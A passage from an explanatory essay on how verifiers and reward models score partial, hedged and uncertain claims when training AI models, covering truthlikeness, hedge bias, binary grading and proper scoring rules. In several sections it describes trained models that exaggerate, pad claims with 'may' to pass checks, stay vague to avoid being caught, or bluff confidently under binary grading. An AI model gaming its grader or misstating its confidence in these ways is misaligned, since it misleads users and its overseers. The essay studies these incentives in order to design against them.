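Tichý replied that the two vocabularies don't express the same claims. He held that a possible state's neighbours are part of what identifies it. "Cold, rainy and windy" is one step from the truth in the first system, and its supposed translation is three steps away in the second, so on his view the two cannot be the same state. This avoids the contradiction, but people who use different vocabularies may then have no common standard of closeness. Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, accepts that truthlikeness is relative to a chosen conceptual framework, and would compare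 rival theories by translating them into a larger language that contains both.

Eyre (2024), in *Corroboration and uncertainty*, replaces the yes/no features with measurements. Each ordinary feature is about +1 on a typical hot, rainy or windy day and −1 on a typical cold, dry or still one. Temperature times rain gives a "minnesotan" score, and temperature times wind gives an "arizonan" score. A single mistake about temperature makes all three of Miller's numbers wrong, so treating these as separate errors counts the same mistake three times. Eyre corrects for this by working out how errors in the original measurements carry over into the new ones. The three claims then get penalties of 4, 8 and 12 in both vocabularies, so their original ranking is unchanged.

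This is the most useful reply for someone designing a verifier, but it depends on Eyre's assumption that the errors in temperature, rain and wind are equal in size and independent of each other. Eyre acknowledges that different assumptions would reverse the ranking. The designer still has to decide which mistakes count as separate.

The same reversal can happen with ordinary quantities. In the drug trial, 10% of untreated patients and 7.1% of treated patients died, a difference of 2.9 percentage points. Suppose one model gives the rates as 11% and 8.1%, and another gives them as 10.5% and 6.6%.

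| What the grader compares | Total error, first model | Total error, second model |
|---|---|---|
| The two death rates | 1 + 1 = 2 points | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point |
| The untreated rate and the difference | 1 + 0 = 1 point | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 points |

The second model is closer if the grader compares the two rates, and the first is closer if it compares the untreated rate and the difference. Both pairs of numbers contain the same information and neither is artificial, so we can't choose between them by asking which is more natural. Under Eyre's method, the grader would compare the two rates if errors in them are independent, as chance errors in the two arms of a trial are. The errors would not be independent if a model had learned the difference from a headline and guessed the rates.

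Partial credit depends on how a grader splits a claim into parts. As a single statement, "the drug cut deaths by half" is false and earns 0. If the grader splits it into "the drug affected deaths", "the effect was a reduction" and "the reduction was 50%", two of the three parts are true. If the grader instead asks whether the reduction was at least 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the claim is right on the first two of these five points. None of these scores is correct in general. A designer can defend a way of splitting claims by pointing to what readers need to know, but should choose it before seeing the answers.

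### Why a probable claim can be far from the truth

A calibrated verifier avoids the problem of cutting claims into parts by giving only the probability that the whole claim is true. But high probability is a poor guide to how close a claim is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of the claim that there are zero or more planets, which is certain to be true but contains almost no information. The complete truth about a subject is as close to the truth as a claim can be, but it is the least probable true claim, because it has the most content and so the most ways to be wrong.

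Any well-informed verifier would assign a probability near 1 to the claim "The drug changed deaths by less than 90% in either direction." An agent rewarded with this probability would do well to make such claims all the time. A doctor would learn far more from "The drug cut deaths by 30%", even though it is false on a strict reading.

A verifier can also estimate a claim's closeness to the truth without knowing the truth. Niiniluoto's method is to calculate how close the claim would be to each possible truth, then average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose that a verifier assigns equal probability to true cuts of 28%, 29% and 31%, and none to any other value. The claim "30%" then has a probability of 0. By the crude formula from the drug example, which subtracts the relative error from 1, its closeness would be 0.93, 0.97 or 0.97, so its expected closeness is about 0.95. A graded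 verifier that is unsure of the answer can therefore give a high score to a claim it has ruled out.

### Errors of sign and errors of size

A directionally correct claim such as "by half" is wrong only about size. Statisticians distinguish errors of size (Type M, for magnitude) from errors of direction (Type S, for sign). *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines measures of both, using the statistically significant results from many hypothetical repetitions of a study. The Type S error rate is the share of these results with the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, which measures Type M error, is their average size, ignoring sign, divided by the true size. Both measures describe a study design, but the same distinction works for a single claim. "By half" has the right sign but exaggerates a 29% cut by a factor of 1.7.

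Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-percentage-point difference was statistically significant. Based on other research on births, they expect any real difference to be well under 1 point. A study of 2,972 people could reach significance only if it found a difference of more than about 6.5 points in either direction, so any significant result would greatly exaggerate the true difference.

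| True difference | Chance that a significant result has the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19% | 8 times |
| 0.3 points | about 40% | 25 times |
| 0.1 points | 46% | 77 times |

This problem is much smaller in larger studies of larger effects. A study's power is its chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. At the usual target of 80% power, significant results exaggerate the effect by 12% on average and almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, but the sign becomes unreliable only below about 10%.

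An honest agent that repeats published findings will sometimes get the direction of an effect right but overstate its size without meaning to. When a study has between roughly 10% and 50% statistical power, the direction of its finding is much more trustworthy than the size, so it makes sense to give some credit for direction. This argument fails for studies with very low power, because the direction they report may be little better than a coin toss.

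Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that they help little in designing studies or interpreting results, and recommends testing against a minimum effect and adjusting estimates for bias instead. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised that Gelman called the calculations' value rhetorical and said he would not use the method in practice. These criticisms concern the use of the error rates in research, so they don't affect the simpler point that a claim can have the right sign and the wrong size.

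### When the wrong size changes a decision

Whether an error in the size of an effect matters depends on what someone does with the claim. Among 1,000 patients like those in the trial, 100 would die without the drug. "The drug cut deaths by half" implies that treating all of them would avert 50 deaths, but the true number is 29. A hospital that adopts the drug if it averts more than 20 deaths will make the right decision with either number. A hospital that requires more than 40, perhaps because the drug is expensive or has serious side effects, will adopt it by mistake if it relies on the claim.

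A false number leads to the wrong decision when the threshold for acting lies between the claimed value and the true one. "By half" misleads hospitals with thresholds between 29 and 50, while "about 30%" misleads only those with thresholds between 29 and 30. If a hospital's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 deaths, the first claim leads to a wrong decision 21% of the time and the second 1%. This is a practical reason to score claims by their distance from the truth, at least when nobody knows who will use them.

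But two claims equally far from the truth can mislead different people. "The drug cut deaths by 8%" is also off by 21 points, so the crude formula gives it the same 0.28 as "by half". It implies 8 deaths averted, so the hospital with a threshold of 20 would reject the drug, while the other hospital's decision wouldn't change. The direction alone is enough for someone who would use the drug if it saved any lives, which might be reasonable for a cheap drug with no side effects.

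A small error can matter if its effects add up. Asimov notes that the earth's surface curves only 8 inches per mile, but that sailors on long ocean voyages could not work out their position if they treated the earth as flat.

### The dispute over crediting the right direction

"Directionally correct" is also a common defence in public arguments. In *Directionally Correct*, Lonsdale defends such claims because nobody can add every caveat to every statement, and a determined critic can always find a detail to attack. He compares them to chess players' rules of thumb, which are useful despite their exceptions, but accepts that someone building a trigger for a bomb has to be exactly right.

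His argument is stronger for rules of thumb than for numbers. "Develop your knights early" leaves room for exceptions, but "by half" states a definite size. There are better reasons for a verifier to give "by half" some credit. It contains correct information that "the drug raised deaths" does not, and a binary verdict loses that information. Partial credit can also help with training. If a model's answers to a question are "by half", "no effect" and "raised deaths", a strict verifier gives all of them 0, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from the group. Some credit for direction would at least push the model towards the right sign.

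Strict checking of details can also mislead readers about the main point. Astral Codex Ten's *Malicious Streetlight Effects Vs. "Directional Correctness"* describes a fact-check from the 2016 US election. Some people said that illegal immigration across the southern border was near a record high, and a journalist answered with figures showing that few Mexicans were entering illegally. The figures were correct, but many Central Americans were crossing the same border, and the total was near a record. A verifier can make the same mistake if it checks a related claim that is easier to test.

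The essay is equally critical of people who exaggerate and then defend themselves as directionally correct. In one of its examples, a drug increases cancer survival by 5% in rats, and its makers call it a cure for cancer. Anyone who objects then looks pedantic, or seems to be denying that the drug works.

For a verifier, the main danger is that training will reward exaggeration. If only the sign counts, "cut deaths by 90%" earns as much as "cut deaths by 29%". If the reward also includes a score from a reward model that scores striking answers slightly higher, the larger number earns more in total, and training will push the model towards it. Scoring by distance penalizes exaggeration, but the penalty has to be larger than the gain. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten compares this to someone who earns $100 each time he wrecks your lawn and so won't be stopped by a $50 fine. By the crude formula,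 saying "by half" instead of "29%" lowers the score by 0.72, so a bonus of 0.1 for a striking answer would not make it worthwhile. Saying "31%" lowers it by only 0.07, so the same bonus would still reward a small exaggeration.

Correcting a claim may not undo its effect on readers either. Another commenter recalls the Brexit campaign's claim that Britain sent £350 million a week to the EU. Opponents answered that it was £290 million, or £190 million after subtracting the money that came back. By the commenter's account, many listeners concluded that they didn't want to send £200 million. In this anecdote, the false figure drew attention to a fact both sides accepted, that Britain paid the EU more than it got back.

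People who judge claims by their general message may also be too generous to claims they already agree with. Langdon, Helgason and colleagues, in *'It's not literally true, but you get the gist'*, distinguish a statement's literal details from its gist, or overall meaning. They argue that people tolerate and even share claims they know are literally false when they believe the gist, and that partisanship makes people more willing to believe it. IEDP's *The Spreading of Nuanced Truth*, a summary of this work, adds that disputes about a gist are harder to settle because general claims are harder to disprove than specific ones. A human or AI judge told to reward the right general idea could have the same weakness, and its verdicts would be hard to check.

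The best argument for strictness is that an agent can report a direction without stating a false size. "The drug cut deaths" is true, and a binary verifier can accept it, so an agent that knows only the direction can be honest and rewarded without partial credit for "by half". This works only if the verifier accepts answers without a number, and many graders don't when they compare answers with a reference figure. It also doesn't help an agent that sincerely misremembers 29% as 50%, although "false" is an accurate verdict on the size it gave.

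A verifier could also give two binary verdicts on "by half", marking the direction true and the size false. A reader who sees both can decide which one matters. Training usually requires a single number, so the designer still has to choose how much credit to give for a correct direction. The right amount for a cheap, harmless drug would be too generous for an expensive one with serious side effects.

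## Hedged claims and how reward models rank them

An agent that knows only the direction of an effect can leave out its size. An agent that is unsure even of the direction needs a hedge, as in "the drug probably cut deaths". *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports that linguists divide expressions of certainty and uncertainty into strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "maybe". A verifier needs a finer division, because what would make a claim false depends on which part of it the weakener limits.

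| What the hedge limits | Example | When the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | "The drug cut deaths by about 30%" | The true cut is well away from 30%, say 15% |
| Confidence | "The drug probably cut deaths" | The speaker's evidence makes a cut no more likely than not |
| Scope | "Most patients had no side effects" | Half the patients or more had side effects |
| Source | "Studies suggest that the drug cut deaths" | The studies don't point that way |

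A verifier with the trial report can check the claims about precision and scope, but it needs the studies to check the claim about studies. If two small trials found fewer deaths and a later, much larger one found no difference, "two small trials found fewer deaths" is still true, but it will probably mislead a listener who hears only that about the drug.

Confidence is the hardest of these to check. "The drug probably cut deaths" can be a correct thing to say even if the drug did nothing, just as a dry day doesn't refute a 70% forecast of rain. To judge the claim, the verifier would have to know what evidence the speaker had, as well as what the drug did. The verifier can still catch misuse over many claims. If an agent says "probably" 100 times and only 20 of the claims are true, it is using the word wrongly.

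### Three ways to misgrade a hedge

The simplest way for a yes/no verifier to handle a hedge is to delete it and grade the rest. "The drug probably cut deaths" and "the drug certainly cut deaths" then always get the same verdict, so an agent gains nothing by choosing the right word. Suppose it makes 100 claims with 70% confidence in each, says "probably" every time, and 70 of them are true. It has used the word correctly, but the verifier marks 30 claims false. Deleting a scope hedge can even make a true claim false. If 80% of patients had no side effects, "most patients had no side effects" is true but becomes false when the verifier deletes "most".

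Taking a weak hedge literally causes the opposite problem. "The drug may have cut deaths" is true unless the evidence rules it out, and a verifier that has seen only part of the evidence would have to pass "the drug may have raised deaths" as well. An agent could therefore pass almost every check by putting "may" in every sentence.

Some verifiers treat a hedge as a refusal to answer. The SimpleQA Verified grader does something similar when it counts "around 100k" as not attempted. A doctor can learn which way the evidence leans from "the drug probably cut deaths" but not from "I don't know." If both answers get the same reward, the agent has no reason to provide the extra information.

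### Whether models use hedge words consistently

To give the right credit for "probably", a verifier needs a measure of how much confidence the word expresses. It could use a fixed dictionary in which "probably" means 70%, for example, but this works only if models use such words consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. A model could pass even if it used hedges differently from people, for example by consistently using "perhaps" when it was very confident.

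Liu and Cohan told the models to hedge when uncertain, with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate a model's real confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. For each hedge, such as "I think", they averaged this share over all the sentences in which the model used it. The estimate measures consistency, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistake counts as confident.

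On new questions from the same set, these averages predicted a model's confidence with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. A model's averages also differed little from hedge to hedge. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was typically only 8% to 29% of their mean. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, but it also had one of the smallest spreads, and a small spread makes the confidence expressed by each hedge easier to predict.

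Most models can distinguish hedged from unhedged sentences fairly consistently, but they are much less consistent about which hedge is stronger. For 11 of the 13 models, the order of hedges from least to most confident had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between question sets, where 1 means an identical order. That ranking included sentences without any hedge as one of the categories. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it did not fall for one small Qwen model. A verifier is therefore more reliable if it checks only whether a model hedged.

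### How reward models score hedges

Reward models have no written rule for scoring hedges, so researchers have to test how hedging affects the score. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant on 183 questions about capital cities, using 30 common phrasings. Plain answers averaged 4.03, answers that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and answers that expressed uncertainty averaged −1.86.

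Zhou and colleagues also examined four datasets of human choices that OpenAssistant had used to train this reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to ones with strengtheners, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that people are biased against expressions of doubt rather than in favour of expressions of certainty. The bias looks much larger in the reward model. Reward models usually use the logistic function to convert a difference in scores into a predicted chance that a person prefers one answer. If this one does, the gap of 5.89 between plain and weakened answers corresponds to a predicted chance of more than 99% that a person would choose the plain one.

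If a model stops hedging, people will rely on answers they would otherwise have checked. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When an answer began with an expression of uncertainty, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. They took pairs of answers in which one was better, and made copies of each answer with either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). Reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy of an answer to the low-confidence copy, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. To correct this, they trained the reward model further on such copies to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence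 on the worse one.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose a full ranking of the four possible cases. If C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, U is an expression of uncertainty and r is the reward, then a reward model that is capable at the task should satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C + U) ≥ r(I + U) ≥ r(I).

In the ranking, a plain correct answer comes first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. One study tested five reward models on four sets of multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each plain answer was "The answer is" followed by the option, and each hedged answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

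The reward models mostly ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. On school maths, the four newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer in only 0.7% to 5.6% of comparisons. The one exception across all the question sets was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong options.

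Hedging the correct answer also made the reward models less likely to score it above an unhedged wrong answer, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The Skywork model based on Llama led a major leaderboard for reward models, but it scored the hedged correct answer higher in only 26.5% of the maths comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Loss after the remedy (points) |
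|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |

The DeBERTa model is the one Zhou and colleagues had tested. Hedges reduced its accuracy only slightly, but it had little accuracy to lose, since it picked the correct answer only about half the time without them.

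The remedy works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. Fein and colleagues record these for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then subtract the plain average from the hedged average. After scaling to length 1, the difference gives a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with activations h, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

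h′ = h − (p · h)p.

The reward model then scores h′ instead of h. This nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, and average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. When a corrected model could identify the correct answer, it still scored the plain version of that answer higher in 55% to 77% of comparisons. When it could not, it scored the hedged version higher in more than half of comparisons for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The original models apparently already encoded some information about when a hedge is appropriate, but a general bias against hedging hid it.

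Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, and a rather strong one, so their results are little evidence about phrases like "about 30%" or "in most patients". They tested the remedy for hedging by scoring existing answers, without training a language model on the corrected rewards.

Two months later, some of the same researchers argued in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) that removing one bias from a reward model can push training towards another. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open trivia questions. The changes in confidence and accuracy did not occur without the penalty. A correction for hedging could have similar side effects, which scoring a fixed set of answers would not reveal.

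### When hedging pays

The ranking of the four cases determines when an agent that wants reward will hedge. Let the rewards be a for a plain correct answer, b for a hedged correct one, c for a hedged wrong one and d for a plain wrong one. If the agent's credence in its answer, meaning the probability it assigns to being right, is p, it expects

- pa + (1 − p)d from answering plainly
- pb + (1 − p)c from hedging.

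Hedging costs a − b if the answer is right and gains c − d if it is wrong. It therefore pays when (1 − p)(c − d) > p(a − b). If a is above b and c is above d, this is the same as

p < (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d)).

Suppose a confident answer earns a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while a hedged answer earns 0.7 if right and 0.3 if wrong. Hedging then loses 0.3 when the answer is right and gains 0.3 when it is wrong, so the agent should hedge when its credence is below 50%. If hedged answers earn less than confident ones whether right or wrong, the agent should never hedge. Fein and colleagues found this pattern in most of their comparisons. Training on such rewards encourages a model to sound certain even when its credence in the answer is close to zero.

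The same formula shows what each way of misgrading a hedge teaches an agent.

| How the verifier treats hedges | a, b, c, d | When hedging pays |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the four-case ranking in the example | 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | Below 50% credence |
| Deletes the hedge | 1, 1, 0, 0 | It makes no difference |
| Passes anything with "may" | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Always, unless the agent is certain |
| Gives a hedge no credit, like a refusal | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Never |

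A correct ranking doesn't determine the confidence below which the agent should hedge, because that threshold depends on the gaps between the rewards. Rewards of 1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0 are in the same order as in the example, but with them the agent should hedge only when its confidence is below 25%. A verifier that passes any claim containing "may" also satisfies the ranking, since Fein and colleagues allow ties.

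The 50% threshold doesn't suit every hedge. An agent that says "probably" should think its answer more likely right than wrong, but if plain right, hedged right, hedged wrong and plain wrong answers earn 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, it earns more by answering plainly in exactly those cases. The threshold suits "I doubt it, but my best guess is". To reward "probably" for credences between 50% and 90%, the designer needs a threshold of 90%, so hedging a wrong answer must gain nine times as much reward as hedging a right one loses. Rewards of 1, 0.95, 0.45 and 0 achieve this, but a hedged wild guess with a 10% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 on average, half as much as a plain right answer. A designer who wants honest use of mild hedges therefore has to give some wrong answers fairly high rewards, which is a good reason to be cautious about rewarding mild hedges.

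### Evidence that evaluators favour vague or hedged answers

Other researchers have found biases that seem to favour vagueness. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to 100 research questions to make them vaguer. Four reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time on average, and they disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs. Three of the researchers served as the judges because the questions required expert knowledge. Three AI models that compared the answers directly also favoured vagueness more than the human judges did.

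In this study, a vague answer is one that makes many broad claims with little detail. For example, a vague answer might say that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while a specific one would mention that it reduces fat around the organs. The vague version expresses no doubt. A reward model can favour this kind of answer and still penalize "I'm not entirely sure", because a broad claim sounds confident and comprehensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract less criticism in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. An agent could therefore avoid being caught in a mistake by giving less information, without admitting doubt.

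Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, report evidence that is harder to reconcile with a general bias against hedging, because it does involve hedge words. They took 96 answers a model had given to questions about images and changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be". Three AI judges scored the rewritten answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average score, for example, rose from 2.38 to 2.58.

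The rewriting also added an opening phrase, "Based on the visual information in the image", and a sentence of filler at the end, so the hedges may not be what raised the scores. Scoring hedged answers higher was also reasonable, because the judges had flagged between 56% and 64% of the original answers as containing things that weren't in the image. Suppose that 40% of the answers are right, and that a judge gives 1 to a confident right answer, 0.7 to a hedged right one, 0.3 to a hedged wrong one and 0 to a confident wrong one. Hedging every answer then lowers the reward by 0.3 for 40% of them and raises it by 0.3 for the other 60%, so the average rises by 0.06. A judge that follows the four-case ranking would therefore also score hedged answers higher on average when most of the answers are wrong.

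Liang and colleagues found the same tendency in an older AI judge's ratings of a large collection of answers about images. When the two answers in a pair were similar in length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A model trained on preferences from this collection used 2.3 times as many hedges as it had before. On one test, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%.

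This is good evidence that preference training can increase hedging as well as reduce it, but weaker evidence that the judge was rewarding doubt. The count of hedges includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an extra inference, as in "he is carrying a suitcase, suggesting that he is travelling". A judge might prefer such answers for the added interpretation. The comparison before and after training also doesn't adjust for changes in answer length.

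The kind of hedge may matter too. "I'm not entirely sure" draws attention to the speaker's lack of knowledge, while "there appears to be a dog" sounds like a normal way to describe a picture. The evaluators also differ. Fein and colleagues tested reward models that had learned from preferences between answers. Liang and colleagues used general-purpose AI models with a prompt written for a hallucination test, which may have made them more tolerant of caution.

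A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would take correct and wrong answers to the same questions, add one kind of hedge at a time, changing nothing else, and have both reward models and prompted judges score each version. If hedging raised the scores of wrong answers and slightly lowered those of correct ones, the evaluator would be following the four-case ranking. If hedging raised both, the evaluator would be rewarding a style, and a model trained on its scores would learn to hedge even when it was sure.

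## What binary, graded and calibrated scoring pay an honest agent

An agent asked for a number often considers several values possible and has to turn them into one reply. Suppose an agent half remembers the drug trial. It is sure that the drug cut deaths but unsure by how much, and it assigns these probabilities:

| Possible cut in deaths | Probability |
|---|---|
| 25% | 10% |
| 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% or 32% | 9% each |
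| Any whole number from 33% to 41% | 5% each |

It could honestly answer "somewhere between 25% and 41%, most likely near 30%". Whether that answer earns anything depends on the verifier.

An exact-match verifier accepts only the reference figure. The agent's best reply is then "25%", even though it thinks this has a 10% chance of being right and a 90% chance of being too low. "Between 25% and 41%" scores zero, although the agent is certain of it. "About 30%" also scores zero if the verifier rejects approximations. The verifier rewards a precise claim that is probably false over a true approximation.

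A verifier that accepts any true statement has the opposite fault. It gives the same full reward to "between 0% and 100%" as to "between 25% and 41%". If the agent doubts its memory even slightly, the wider range earns more on average because it is more likely to be true. The agent could answer "between zero and a million" every time it is asked how many patients took part in the trial.

A tolerance band rewards an agent for giving the number with the most probability close to it. The table shows each answer's chance of passing, according to the agent's own beliefs.

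| Answer | Exact match | Within 2 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 9% | 45% | 70% |
| 33% | 5% | 33% | 75% |

The best answer is 25% under exact matching, 30% with a tolerance of two points and 33% with a tolerance of five. The agent's beliefs are the same in all three cases, so a reader who doesn't know the tolerance can't infer them from the answer. A relative tolerance also favours larger answers, because it gives them wider bands. If the verifier allows an error of 10% of the true value, "30%" passes for true cuts from 27.3% to 33.3%, a range of about 6 points, while "40%" passes for a range of about 8 points.

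### Why guessing always pays

Kalai and colleagues give a general argument that true/false grading discourages agents from admitting ignorance. It has four premises.

1. The grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and at least one possible response earns 1.
2. "I don't know" earns 0.
3. A wrong answer also earns 0, so an error costs no more than silence.
4. The agent knows these rules but not the correct answer, and it chooses the response with the highest expected score.

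Under binary scoring, whatever the agent believes, it must give some answer a chance p above 0 of being correct. That answer has an expected score of p, and "I don't know" scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice, even when p is small. For example, an agent that knows nothing about people's birthdays has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing one correctly. If it guesses for 3,650 people, it will score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false claims, while an agent that says "I don't know" every time will score 0.

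The proof applies to any reply that the grader always marks 0, including "I don't know" and, if the verifier is strict enough, "about 30%".

The claim that real models bluff for this reason also assumes that the tests developers care about use this grading, and that developers build and choose models to do well on them. The survey of ten benchmarks by Kalai and colleagues supports the first assumption. The second is plausible but harder to measure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the choice a developer faces. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard based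 on accuracy.

### A stated confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. The model is instructed to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

An agent whose answer has a probability p of being correct then expects

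p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it, so the agent should answer only in the first case. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3, which the 2026 paper uses.) A target of 0 gives ordinary true/false grading.

With a tolerance of two points, the half-informed agent's best answer is "30%", which has a 45% chance of passing. Answering is worth about 0.27 at a target of 25%, so the agent should answer. At a target of 50%, it is worth −0.1, so the agent should say it doesn't know.

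Several exams have used penalties like this, including older versions of the American SAT. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty. A model that is told the penalty can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model scores better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

The 2026 paper tests whether this changes which model looks better. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy, this precaution lowered all four models' scores, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 for an error, it raised all four, with Gemini 3 Pro's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. When the penalty was 3 or 9, every model without the precaution scored below zero, which is worse than if it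 had never answered. The models were therefore far too confident even when the question stated the penalty for an error.

### Objections to the target

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is crude, because it ignores the size of an error and leaves no place for hedges. For example, at a target of 50%, the half-informed agent says "I don't know", although it is certain that the cut lies between 25% and 41%.

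In principle, the agent could give a less precise answer instead. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which its confidence is at least t. At a target of 85%, this agent could say "between 28% and 41%", which it believes with 90% confidence. But a grader that accepts ranges and gives every correct answer 1 will give the same score to "between 0% and 100%". Because the target only sets how confident the agent should be, something else has to reward informative answers.

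Another objection is that users rarely state a confidence target. A test that includes one measures whether a model can follow it, which is useful, but doesn't show how cautious the model will be when a user asks a question without one.

Training on stated targets was also difficult. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, varied the target at random during training and found that it had little effect on the model's behavior. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace this to the GRPO formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the formula leaves them unchanged. With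 a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, but subtracting the mean of −4 and dividing by the standard deviation of 5 again gives 1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This exposed another problem. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 1. It is 99 at a target of 99%, so such questions can dominate training. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − t gives 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The agent should still answer exactly when p is above t, but no penalty exceeds 1. With these changes, introduced gradually, a single model learned to abstain more when the target was higher, so the earlier failure was not a flaw in the target itself.

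Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, object that no scoring scheme can remove false answers. They argue that every computable model must fail on infinitely many questions, and they list binary grading as only one of several causes. One of their proofs uses the halting problem: no algorithm can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. But the model in that proof has to output yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid a false answer without solving the problem. The proof therefore limits which questions a model can answer correctly, but doesn't establish how often it has to guess.

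### Scoring a stated probability

An agent's decision to answer shows only that its confidence is above the target. A designer can instead ask the agent to report its confidence as a number q from 0 to 1, and score the report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one.

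The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. Let c be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (q − c)². If the agent believes that its answer has a probability p of passing, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is 0 when q = p and positive otherwise, and the second doesn't depend on q, so the agent does best by reporting its real probability.

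On its own, though, the Brier score gives an agent no reason to answer correctly. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

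A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², which equals 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is therefore

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

This is highest at q = p, where it equals p². For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the rewards are as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
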